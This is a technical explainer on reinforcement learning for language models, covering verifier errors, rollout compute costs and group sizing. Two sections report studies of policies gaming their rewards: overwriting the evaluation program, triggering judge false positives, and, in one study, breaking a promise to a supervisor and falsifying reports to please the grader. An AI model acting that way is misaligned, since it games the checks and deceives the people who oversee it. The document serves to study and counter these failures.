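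The effect of reward errors also depends on which rollouts they affect. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 374 Python problems. In one set of runs, they randomly chose groups and reversed every test result in them. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the late validation score stayed within 1 point of the clean run's 89.0%. At 30% it was about 2 points below the clean run, and from 40% it dropped substantially. The confidence intervals allow for somewhat larger losses.

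Reversing the rewards of 10% of individual rollouts lowered the best validation score from 90.0% to 86.4%, while reversing those of 10% of whole groups lowered it only to 89.1%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably contributes to the difference. If all 16 rollouts for a prompt fail, reversing the whole group's rewards leaves them equal, so there is still no gradient. Reversing just one gives that wrong rollout an advantage of about 3.9, the largest possible in a group of 16.

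Random errors harm some models much more than others. Gupta and Joshi cite maths experiments in which the verifier's verdicts were reversed for a fixed share of questions. With 40% of questions affected, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% affected, although *J* was still 0.4.

### How often verifiers are wrong

The table shows three measurements from the review by Gupta and Joshi. The last two columns are calculated from the formulas above, again assuming that gradient size is unrelated to reward.

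| Scorer for maths answers | FPR | FNR | *J* | Rollouts needed at *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 1.2 times as many |
| Language-model verifier | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 3.8 times as many |
| AceMath-7B reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 2.5 times as many |

The first two rows come from the MATH-500 benchmark. The third comes from a test with artificially corrupted wrong answers, which may be easier to reject than a policy's own mistakes.

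Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. They accept 86% to 93% of correct maths answers on average, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions, where answers take more varied forms. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct.

Unit tests more often accept wrong answers. The original tests for MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger test set rejected, although only about half of those programs were wrong on inspection. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software repositories, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks. Added tests can instead reject correct answers. When language models wrote tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of the new tests wrongly rejected the reference solution.

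Judges also tend to accept too much, and short responses with no content can fool some of them. On average, a set of such responses fooled Llama-3-70B about 81% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B about 67%, GPT-4o about 15% and o1 about 6%. A panel of judges helps less than one might expect, because the judges make similar mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine judges were worth about two independent votes.

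A judge's errors can greatly affect training. Plesner and colleagues replaced test execution with a language model that read the code and predicted which tests would pass. The policy's best score was 90.0% with real tests, 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each result with a model verifier comes from a single run, and the two verifiers differed in both the number and kinds of errors they made.

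A single error rate can also hide large differences between prompts. One verifier that worked without a reference answer rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. Its *J* was therefore lower on the problems where correct rollouts were rare.

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

The *J* analysis assumes that errors don't depend on what the rollout contains. Suppose instead that a verifier accepts correct rollouts and also any rollout containing a certain phrase. At the start, 25% of rollouts are correct, 1% are wrong but contain the phrase, and 74% are wrong without it. The false-positive rate is 1.3% and *J* is about 0.99, which looks excellent.

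The average reward is 0.26, so a rollout with the phrase gets an advantage of 0.74, the same as a correct solution, and training reinforces both. Solving problems takes different reasoning on each prompt, but the phrase works on all of them, so it can spread faster. It is also the only way to earn a reward on prompts that the policy never solves. As more wrong rollouts contain the phrase, the false-positive rate approaches 1 and *J* approaches 0.

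*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested the effect of wrong rewards by building errors into the verifier for simple arithmetic tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi, one trigger for these errors reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, and another made it level off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. If the average reward in a group is above 0.5, such a trigger has a negative expected advantage, and training makes it rarer. The loss of accuracy depended on how common the trigger was at the start and how much advantage it gave. Neither the overall error rate nor *J* predicted the loss well.

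Unintended reward errors have the same effect. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, more than 94% of a policy's outputs became the same empty formula because the judge accepted it. In another, five of ten maths runs collapsed, most of them within about 170 steps. A policy that could overwrite its evaluation program did so in 99.9% of rollouts and ended up solving 1.2% of problems.

A policy can also pick up this behaviour from its fine-tuning data. One study fine-tuned six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six started cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed.

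Many systematic errors are harder to exploit. In one study, gaps in the MBPP tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.2, and false positives didn't increase over 800 steps. A likely reason is that the gaps differ from problem to problem, so no single habit exploits them all.

Wrong reference answers fall in between. Average maths accuracy fell by 1.5 points when researchers replaced 10% of the reference answers with the model's own most typical mistakes, and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. The policy can't affect which labels are wrong, but these labels reward mistakes it already tends to make.

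False negatives can change behaviour too. In one experiment, a verifier rejected answers in English, and the policy learned to answer in Chinese. This matters little if the aim is only to solve the problem, but it shows that a policy can learn to avoid a verifier's false negatives as well as to trigger its false positives.

### Can random rewards improve a model?

If rewards are completely random, *J* is 0 and the model should not improve. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and Qwen's gain was much smaller on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

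"Spurious Rewards" attributes the improvement from random rewards to clipping. With random rewards, positive and negative advantages cancel on average, but clipping limits some updates and not others, so the updates can still have a systematic bias. According to the paper, this bias favours habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, and doing so more often may help it.

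Another group points to contamination, meaning the model may have seen the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that neither model could have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

A third group calculated that the clipping effect is too small to act as a training signal. The group also found that random rewards improved models outside the Qwen family, and argues that the gains depend on how strong the model already is.

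Contamination explains well why the gain was large on MATH-500 and small on newer problems, but it doesn't easily explain gains in other model families. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the question remains open. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must have come from the model's existing abilities or from the training procedure. This makes a test of a new reward hard to interpret without a random-reward run for comparison.

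### Remedies and what they cost

A trainer who knows the error rates can correct the reward by replacing *r* with (*r* − FPR)/*J*, which has the right expected value for both correct and wrong rollouts. But dividing by *J* magnifies the noise as much as the signal, so the example with *J* = 0.6 would still need 2.7 times as many rollouts. In GRPO, the correction also has to come after group normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it.

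Another version of the correction needs only the false-negative rate. A trainer can estimate that rate during the run by sending about 10% of the rule checker's rejections to a small verifier model. In a test where the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, this version raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. The gains were smaller with real verifiers. The table compares the main remedies, with results collected by Gupta and Joshi.

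| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the gradient for known error rates | Gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers, and up to 6.7 with reward models | Needs error estimates; failed when wrong labels matched the model's own mistakes |
| Send the rule checker's rejections to a 1.5-billion-parameter model | Gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points | 6% more time per step; the small model's false-positive rate is unknown |
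| Combine a rule checker with a model verifier | Gain of 2.3 points | 25.7% more training time |
| Fine-tune the judge on known triggers | Mean false positives during training fell from 655 to 42; no collapses, compared with eight before | Newly found triggers still worked 9% to 31% of the time |
| Repair the 18 worst test suites | Removed about half of the false positives | Covers only the tasks someone has audited |
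| Secure the graders of tool-using agents | Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% | Separate work for each environment |
| Alternate with a trusted verifier | Every 10 steps turned plateaus into delays | Preventing collapse took one every 2 steps, and the policy kept producing the trigger |
| Reduce the advantage of rollouts whose internal activations match a known shortcut | Cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9%; problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0% | Needs access to the model's internals; tested on one exploit |

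A more accurate verifier doesn't always train a much better model. xVerify, a trained answer checker, is far more accurate than the rule-based Math-Verify on a fixed test, but using it as the reward added only 0.8 points. Adding a small verifier to review only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects seems worthwhile when the main problem is that the checker rejects correct answers. However, the small verifier can't catch wrong answers that the checker has already accepted, and it can add false positives of its own.

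*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes learning only from rejected rollouts when a verifier's rejections are reliable but its acceptances aren't. False positives then never earn a reward, and training doesn't require knowing the verifier's error rates. However, a rejection shows the model what to avoid but not which of the many alternatives to prefer.

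Few of these remedies have been tested against more than one kind of error. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Until broader evidence exists, the most useful precaution is to score a sample of the policy's current outputs with a separate, trusted check throughout training. When a policy exploits a reward model or verifier, the training reward rises while the trusted score stays flat or falls.

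### Learning to please the grader

A policy that exploits a trigger may have learned only that one exploit. It may also have learned, more generally, to work out what the grader rewards and do that, even when its users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking and describes a way to measure it.

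Researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain Python style and users prefer the alternative. The other copy's documents reverse this. If each copy then writes in the style that the grader rewards in its documents, its behaviour depends on the grader's preference and not the users'. The documents have to give the grader and the users different preferences, because a model trained only on documents about the grader might treat the grader's preference as the users' too.

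Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights OpenAI model, that they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right target, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The researchers think this version had learned its role less thoroughly.

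They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly on average across 14 coding evaluations. There was much less change in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

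In another test, this time of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Told the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar change. Training models to exploit their tests had a related effect, increasing the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

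These results are good evidence that reward-seeking increased during this run. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including that later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, and found that none accounted for the change. The o3 results come from a single run and from checkpoints that differ from the released model, so they don't show how often deployed models behave this way.

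A more accurate grader may not prevent reward-seeking. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers intend, a model that tries to do what they intend and a model that tries to get a high score from the grader can produce the same rollouts. The gradient then favors neither model, and their behavior differs only when the two goals conflict.

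## What does it cost to generate rollouts?

Larger batches and unreliable verifiers both increase the number of rollouts needed. Generating rollouts takes about a quarter of the arithmetic operations in a training step, but from about half to more than nine-tenths of the step's time.

### Counting operations

To produce one token, a model uses each of its *N* weights in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2*N* operations. Training repeats this forward pass and adds a backward pass, which computes the gradient and costs about twice as much, for a total of 6*N* per token. With 32 billion weights and 8.2 million tokens, one step of the running example takes

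$$\text{generation: } 2 \times 3.2\times10^{10} \times 8.2\times10^{6} \approx 5.2\times10^{17}, \qquad \text{training: } 6 \times 3.2\times10^{10} \times 8.2\times10^{6} \approx 1.6\times10^{18}$$

Generation is therefore 25% of the total. A KL penalty adds 2*N* per token, because the reference model also processes every rollout. The count leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones, which takes more compute as the text gets longer.

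Some models use only part of their weights for each token. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token. Beam therefore needs less arithmetic per token than the 32-billion-parameter model in the running example, but all 501 billion parameters must fit in memory.

### Why generation is slow

An H100, a GPU common in data centres, can perform about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the 64 billion operations needed for one token would take 0.065 milliseconds. But the GPU also has to read every weight from memory. At two bytes per weight, that is 64 GB, which takes about 19 milliseconds to read at 3.35 TB per second, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Because each token depends on the one before it, the GPU has to generate a rollout's tokens one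 after another, and a rollout of 8,000 tokens takes about 2.5 minutes.

Training avoids this problem because the rollout already exists. The GPU can process all 8,000 tokens in parallel and use each weight thousands of times after reading it once.

Generation is more efficient when many rollouts run together, because a single read of the weights produces a token for each of them. About 300 rollouts would keep the arithmetic units busy, but memory runs out long before that. For every token so far, the software stores attention results known as keys and values to avoid recomputing them. If the model has 64 layers, and each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers per token at two bytes per number, this KV cache takes up 0.26 MB per token and 2.1 GB for a full rollout. The weights leave 16 GB of the H100's 80 GB free, enough for seven rollouts.

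Splitting one copy of the weights across the eight GPUs of a server works better. It leaves 576 GB for the cache, enough for 256 full-length rollouts, so the running example's 1,024 rollouts take four rounds. An average pass reads 64 GB of weights and 268 GB of cache, which takes about 12 milliseconds at the GPUs' combined memory bandwidth. The table extends this calculation to longer rollouts and compares the results with training on eight such GPUs at 40% of their peak arithmetic speed.

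| Rollout length | Rollouts in memory at once | Generation time | Training time | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 256 | 7 minutes | 8 minutes | 44% |
| 16,000 tokens | 128 | 26 minutes | 17 minutes | 61% |
| 32,000 tokens | 64 | 106 minutes | 33 minutes | 76% |

When rollouts become twice as long, only half as many fit in memory and each needs twice as many passes, so generation takes four times as long. Training time roughly doubles. At 32,000 tokens, attention makes training somewhat slower than this, which would slightly lower the last share. The table is a best case for generation because it ignores communication between GPUs and assumes all rollouts are equally long.

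Beam shrinks its key-value cache in two ways. Groups of six attention heads share one set of keys and values, and five out of every six layers look back only 512 tokens. For a sequence of 8,000 tokens, the short-range layers alone reduce the cache to a little over a fifth of what it would otherwise be.

### Waiting for the longest rollout

Rollout lengths vary widely in practice. In *SortedRL*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that about 80% of a batch of 512 rollouts from an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model ended within 3,000 tokens, while 5% continued towards the length limit.

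In a synchronous run, the update can't start until the last rollout has finished. Suppose 90% of the rollouts in the running example had 6,000 tokens and 10% had 26,000, which keeps the average at 8,000. At 19 milliseconds per token, the short ones would finish in under two minutes and the long ones in just over eight. If no new rollouts replaced the finished ones, 69% of the available capacity would go unused. The long rollouts wouldn't speed up much as the others finished, because every pass still has to read all the weights. Splitting each copy of the model across more GPUs shortens the wait, whereas buying GPUs to hold more copies doesn't, but the GPUs sharing a copy then spend more time communicating.

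Gholipour and colleagues timed the first 60 steps of synchronous runs and found that generation took 49% of the average step on a workload based on production traffic and 58% on a version with longer reasoning. They cite earlier studies that found shares of about 70%, 85% and, with long outputs, over 90%. Zhang and colleagues report a share of up to 70% with a limit of 16,000 tokens, and that generating one batch with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes.

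Length explains much of the difference between these figures, but Gholipour and colleagues also list model size, group size, scoring time and system design. A low share doesn't always mean that rollouts are quick to generate. If a slow judge doubled the step time, generation's share would halve even though generation took just as long.

Faster generation can shorten a training step by at most the share of the step spent on generation. Halving generation time shortens the step by about 25% if generation takes 49% of it, and by 45% if it takes 90%.

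### What whole runs use

The most detailed public energy figures come from Morrison and colleagues, who measured the development of the Olmo 3 models. Post-training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 98,464 kWh, including data-centre overhead. Post-training the instruction-following model used 5,659 kWh, about one-seventeenth as much. Both figures exclude the stages that the two models share. During reinforcement learning, the trainer processed 18.7 billion tokens for the reasoning model and 564 million for the instruction-following model.

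Generation took 87% of the reasoning model's total energy, or about 4.6 kWh per million tokens the trainer used. At that rate, one step of the running example would use nearly 40 kWh. The generating GPUs drew about 600 watts each, while the trainer's GPUs drew only 130 to 220 watts because they spent about 75% of their time waiting for rollouts. They waited this long even though the run was asynchronous, with generation and training overlapping.

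The final run also uses only a small share of the compute. Olmo's developers used 91% to 93% of their reinforcement learning GPU-hours on failed runs, experiments and tuning, or 10 to 13 GPU-hours for every one in a final run.

The compute used for reinforcement learning has grown quickly relative to pretraining. The table compares the two in GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they ran. Beam's numbers are derived from its technical report, Olmo's come from Morrison and colleagues, and the others come from Lambert.

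| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | 0.05 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think (2025) | 1.05 million | 0.10 million, including preference tuning | 0.09 |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million | about 0.44 million | about 4 |

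The last row needs some care. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a model with 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and credits its gains partly to "more efficient pre-training and a large, unified RL run". Lambert had to estimate the number of GPUs used for pretraining, and the ratio is high in large part because that pretraining took less than three days. Beam's reinforcement learning took about 16 times as many GPU-hours as Inkling's, although the two runs used different numbers and perhaps different types of GPU.

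Lambert points out that reinforcement learning spends much of its time sampling, so it accounts for a smaller share of operations than of GPU-hours. Beam's pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens, at 6*N* operations each, took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Generating a token and training on it once takes 8*N* operations, so 100 million rollouts would have to average nearly 180,000 tokens each to need as many. If Beam's rollouts were shorter on average, its reinforcement learning used fewer operations than its pretraining, despite taking at least 1.7 times as many GPU-hours.

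Post-training the Olmo reasoning model took 9% as many GPU-hours as its pretraining but only 7% as much energy. It therefore used less energy per GPU-hour, as one would expect if some of the GPUs were often idle.

Lambert also reproduces figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis on what Anthropic and OpenAI together use their computing power for. The share for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while the share for pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The figures for the later quarters are estimates, and neither company has published such a breakdown.

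### Tools, sandboxes and growing contexts

Models that use tools, often called agents, need computing resources beyond those used to generate tokens. A coding agent, for example, needs its own sandbox to edit files and run tests. According to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026), Reflection ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes for Beam, including those for evaluations and experiments. At the peak, its environments used 883,006 virtual CPUs across 23 clusters, or about 84 virtual CPUs per GPU in the reinforcement learning run.

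The agent also has to read what its tools return, a step called prefill. The software can process all the new tokens in parallel, so each takes less time than a generated token, but there can be many more of them. Suppose an agent takes 50 turns, reading 1,500 new tokens and writing 500 in each. By the end, the conversation contains 100,000 tokens. If the software reprocessed the entire conversation at every turn, it would read about 2.5 million tokens to write 25,000.

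If the KV cache is kept between turns, the model only has to process the 75,000 new tokens. In this example 97% of the input comes from the cache, yet the model still processes three times as many new input tokens as it generates. Reflection saw the same effect with Beam, where more than 94% of the input came from the cache but new input still exceeded generated text for much of the run. A high cache-hit rate is therefore a poor measure of how much input the model still has to process.

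Weight updates add to this work. When Beam's weights changed mid-turn, the model finished the turn with the old cache, then recomputed the cache for the whole conversation at the start of the next turn. Late in the 50-turn example, one such update would make the model reread nearly 100,000 tokens, more than all the new input in the rollout. Prefill can also delay other rollouts on the same GPUs, so Reflection's engineers scheduled it in waves, with time for generation in between.

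While a rollout waits for a tool call, it produces nothing, and its cache either occupies memory or has to be rebuilt afterwards. Running more rollouts at once can keep the GPUs busy during these waits, up to a point. Beam's system handled up to 110,000 concurrent rollouts on up to 8,576 GPUs for generation, or about 13 per GPU, alongside up to 1,920 GPUs for training. In tests before the run, concurrency beyond the system's capacity made each rollout slower without increasing total output.

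Slow tools and long conversations also widen the spread of completion times. For this reason, Prime Intellect, a company that develops open training software, considers asynchronous training the only practical way to scale up long agent rollouts.

Scoring can also take substantial computation. For many of Inkling 2 Small's coding tasks, a second agent judged how the model had approached the problem, in addition to the unit tests. Reflection limited this computation by sending the judge only rollouts that had already passed the automated checks. The judge could therefore overrule a pass, but could not accept a correct solution that the checks had rejected.

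### Generating the same rollouts faster

A faster step saves money only if the run doesn't need many more steps. If a method cuts the time per step by 30% but needs 50% more steps to reach the same accuracy, the run takes 5% longer. Gholipour and colleagues compared 80 methods and found that only 12 were reported to reduce both the cost of running rollouts and the amount of rollout work needed for learning. Methods that don't change the distribution of rollouts are less likely to need extra steps.

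Speculative decoding is one of them. A small draft model proposes several tokens in a row, and the policy then checks them all in a single pass. This costs little extra time, because reading the weights takes up most of the pass anyway. Let π(*v*) be the policy's probability for token *v* and *q*(*v*) the draft model's. The software accepts a proposed token with probability min(1, π(*v*)/*q*(*v*)). If it rejects one, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement in proportion to max(π(*v*) − *q*(*v*), 0). The total probability of ending up with token *v* is

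$$\underbrace{\min(\pi(v), q(v))}_{\text{accepted}} + \underbrace{\max(\pi(v)-q(v),\,0)}_{\text{replacement}} = \pi(v)$$

The result is therefore an exact sample from the policy, however poor the draft model is. A poor draft model only makes the method slower. If the policy accepts each proposed token with probability α and the draft has *k* tokens, one pass produces an average of

$$\frac{1-\alpha^{k+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

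tokens. With α = 0.8 and *k* = 4, that is 3.4 tokens. A draft model with 2 billion parameters would need about 5 milliseconds to write the four tokens on an H100, so a lone rollout of 8,000 tokens would take 57 seconds instead of 153. If training changed the policy and α fell to 0.5, it would take 99 seconds. Reflection built a draft model of about this size, with 1.93 billion parameters, for serving the finished Beam model.

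These calculations assume a GPU that is otherwise nearly idle. With hundreds of rollouts running at once, the arithmetic units have less spare capacity, and rejected drafts waste a larger share of it. Speculative decoding should therefore help most near the end of a batch, when only a few long rollouts are still running.

All 16 rollouts in a group begin with the same prompt, so the software can process it once and share the cache. This prefix reuse saves little for a short maths problem, but if the prompt contains 20,000 tokens of code from a repository, it cuts the number of prompt tokens processed per group from 320,000 to 20,000. Sending a request to a GPU that already holds the prefix avoids recomputation, but sending too many there creates a queue. Software that distributes requests, such as Dynamo, has to balance the two (NVIDIA, 2026). Queues can still form when every GPU gets the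 same number of requests, because some rollouts take much longer than others.

Cached results are exact, apart from rounding, only while the weights stay the same. After an update, the cache still holds results from the previous policy, so Beam's system eventually recomputes it.

Schedulers can also use continuous batching, which starts a waiting rollout as soon as another finishes. Morrison and colleagues estimate that this kept 54% of computation from being wasted in Olmo's runs. In a synchronous run, however, eventually no rollouts are left to start, and the last long ones run almost alone.

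Zhang and colleagues address this by starting more rollouts than a single update needs. Once enough have finished, the scheduler stops the rest and sends the finished ones to the trainer, sorted by length. One version discards the partial rollouts and returns their prompts to the queue. The other keeps the partial text and the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, then continues the text with the new weights. Neither version loads new prompts until it has used all the current ones, so that slow prompts aren't skipped.

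This cut idle capacity from 74% to less than 6%. In principle, that allows about 3.6 times as much generation on the same hardware, though some of the extra work goes into rollouts that the first version throws away. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached the same score on logic puzzles with 41% fewer samples. In maths, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 3.9% to 18.4% higher than the baseline after training on the same amount of data.

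The scheduling can favour short responses. Suppose that half of a prompt's rollouts are short and half are long, and that the scheduler discards the long ones and tries them once more. If it keeps all the second attempts, 75% of the prompt's rollouts will be short. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which their rule for loading prompts only partly offsets. Sorting also places short and often easier examples in the earlier updates, and they think this ordering contributed to the higher scores. The fall in idle capacity is therefore clear evidence of faster generation, but the gains in accuracy may come from the changed order of the training data.

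### Savings that change the rollouts

Storing the weights at 8 bits instead of 16 halves the time needed to read them. On a single H100, it also frees 32 GB for the KV cache, so the cache can hold 22 rollouts of 8,000 tokens instead of seven. Together, these changes would allow about four times as many tokens per second, after counting the time to read the larger cache.

However, the rounded weights define a slightly different policy from the one the trainer updates. Reflection reports that the 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Beam retain much of the 16-bit model's measured ability. This is weak evidence that low precision is safe for generating training data, because two models can score equally well on a benchmark while giving different probabilities to the same tokens.

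A limit on length saves time mainly by removing the longest waits. In the earlier example, with 10% of rollouts at 26,000 tokens, a limit of 16,000 would cut total tokens by only 12.5% but the wait for the last rollout by 38%. It would also change the reward, because correct rollouts that were cut off would count as failures. If the model solved the prompt 25% of the time and half of its long rollouts were correct, the measured success rate would fall to 20%. Training would then make correct long solutions less likely, along with wrong ones. Leaving unfinished rollouts out of the update avoids this, but the model then learns only from shorter ones.

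Developers can instead reward the model for being brief. Reflection penalised Beam for using unnecessary tokens, and its chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that a naive penalty teaches a model not to solve the task. For example, suppose success earns a reward of 1 and a full attempt incurs a penalty of 0.1. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, the expected reward for trying is −0.05, so giving up immediately is better. At a success rate of 25%, the expected reward is 0.15, so trying is worthwhile. A fixed penalty therefore discourages effort on prompts where the model rarely succeeds. Antonoglou says that enough reinforcement learning eventually produced a model that was both brief and successful, and that the company gave up nothing for it, though he offered no comparison with a run without the penalty.

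## How should a fixed rollout budget be divided?

The total number of rollouts in a training run, *C*, is the product of three numbers that the developer chooses:

$$C = P \times G \times M$$

Here *P* is the number of prompts per batch, *G* the number of rollouts per prompt and *M* the number of updates. In the running example, with 64 prompts and 16 rollouts for each, a budget of 1,024,000 rollouts allows 1,000 updates and uses about 8.2 billion tokens. Doubling *G* to 32 reduces *M* to 500, unless the developer also halves *P*.

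More prompts make each batch more representative of the training set. More rollouts per prompt reduce sampling noise and raise the chance that a hard prompt produces both a success and a failure. More updates let the policy improve more often, so later rollouts come from a better model. Gong and colleagues' error formula covers only *P* and *G*, because it describes the gradient of a single update.

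For a single prompt, theory favours more updates. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, adapt a known convergence bound for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer. After *M* updates, the policy's distance from the best possible reward is at most of the order of

$$\frac{a}{G M} + \frac{b}{M}$$

The first term comes from sampling noise and depends only on the total number of rollouts. The second depends only on the number of updates. If *a* = 100 and *b* = 1, dividing 1,000 rollouts into 1,000 updates of one rollout each gives a total of 0.101, while dividing them into 10 updates of 100 rollouts each gives 0.2. In real training runs, small groups often didn't do best, although the formula implies that they always should.

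### The best group size grows with the budget

Cheng and colleagues used about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours to train three models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on two sets of maths problems, 6,000 easy and 5,000 hard. Before this training, the model solved the easy problems 30% to 60% of the time and each hard problem at most once in 16 attempts.

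They varied *P* from 32 to 1,024 and *G* from 8 to 2,048, with a cap of 65,536 rollouts per update on the easy set and 16,384 on the hard set. They scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, which had worked better in their tests than keeping it constant or scaling it proportionally. For each group size, they then fitted a curve of validation reward against rollouts used. The best group size for a given budget is the one whose curve is highest at that budget.

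Runs with small groups improved faster at first than runs with large groups but levelled off earlier, so the best group size rose with the budget. With 32 prompts per batch on the easy set, it rose to 512, which is 16,384 rollouts per update, or 16 times the running example's batch. Groups of up to 2,048 did no better. On the hard set, the best size levelled off sooner, and runs with groups of 512 ended with a lower reward than runs with smaller groups.

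On hard problems, a larger group is more likely to include a rare success, but it also uses more rollouts on problems the model never solves. Under a fixed budget, smaller groups allow more updates on problems the model already solves occasionally.

Larger groups also helped for different reasons on the two sets. Cheng and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts, and consistency, the share solved all four times.

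| | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Main benefit of larger groups | Consistency | Coverage |
| Spread in validation reward when *G* varies | 9.2% | 3.1% |
| Spread in validation reward when *P* varies | 1.9% | 2.2% |

On the easy set, the model could already find a correct answer, so most of the possible improvement was in finding one every time. On the hard set, larger groups found more of the rare first solutions. Coverage and consistency conflicted most on problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row, where larger groups kept improving coverage but consistency peaked at groups of 64.

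The single-prompt theory probably fails because prompts interfere with one another. With groups of 8, some of the easy problems ended training with success rates near zero, although the model initially solved each of them at least 30% of the time. With groups of 128 and the same total number of rollouts, progress was more even. The uneven progress with groups of 8 resembles the ray interference that Qu and colleagues saw when they mixed easy and hard problems.

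A more accurate baseline doesn't explain the benefit of large groups. In one test, Cheng and colleagues generated 256 rollouts per prompt and used them all to compute the baseline, but trained on only a random 64. This worked about as well as ordinary groups of 64, and worse than training on all 256. They conclude that large groups help through broader exploration. But training on all 256 also averages the gradient over four times as many rollouts, so lower noise could explain some of the difference.

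Hardware often fixes the batch size, so the developer chooses only how to split the batch between the number of prompts, *P*, and the group size, *G*. On the easy set, short runs did best with many prompts and small groups, and longer runs did best with fewer prompts and larger groups. The hard set showed no steady trend. Cheng and colleagues recommend first choosing *G* for the budget, then choosing the smallest *P* that trains stably, and using the rest of the budget for updates.

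The exact numbers don't transfer to other runs. With an easy set of 500 problems instead of 6,000, the best group size levelled off at 256, and groups of 512 overfitted. Large groups also beat groups of 8 at high budgets for the other two models, but the best size differed. With PPO instead of GRPO, larger groups again did better on the hard set, but results for the large sizes were hard to tell apart on the easy set.

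### Why five rollouts can beat 64

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths problems with either 5 or 64 rollouts per prompt. The model learned faster per training example with 64 rollouts, but early in training 5 rollouts were more efficient per arithmetic operation, especially on hard problems. The gap then narrowed, and both settings reached similar final scores.

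Both studies found that small groups do best when the budget is small. They disagree about long runs, where Cheng and colleagues found that large groups reached higher final performance and Bansal and colleagues saw no lasting advantage from them.

The learning rate is a likely reason. Bansal and colleagues kept every other setting the same, so the runs with 64 rollouts used 12.8 times as many rollouts per update at the same learning rate. The square-root rule would have raised the rate about 3.6-fold. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, doubling the batch without changing the learning rate increased the rollouts needed to reach a target by 67%, whereas doubling it with the adjusted rate didn't increase them measurably.

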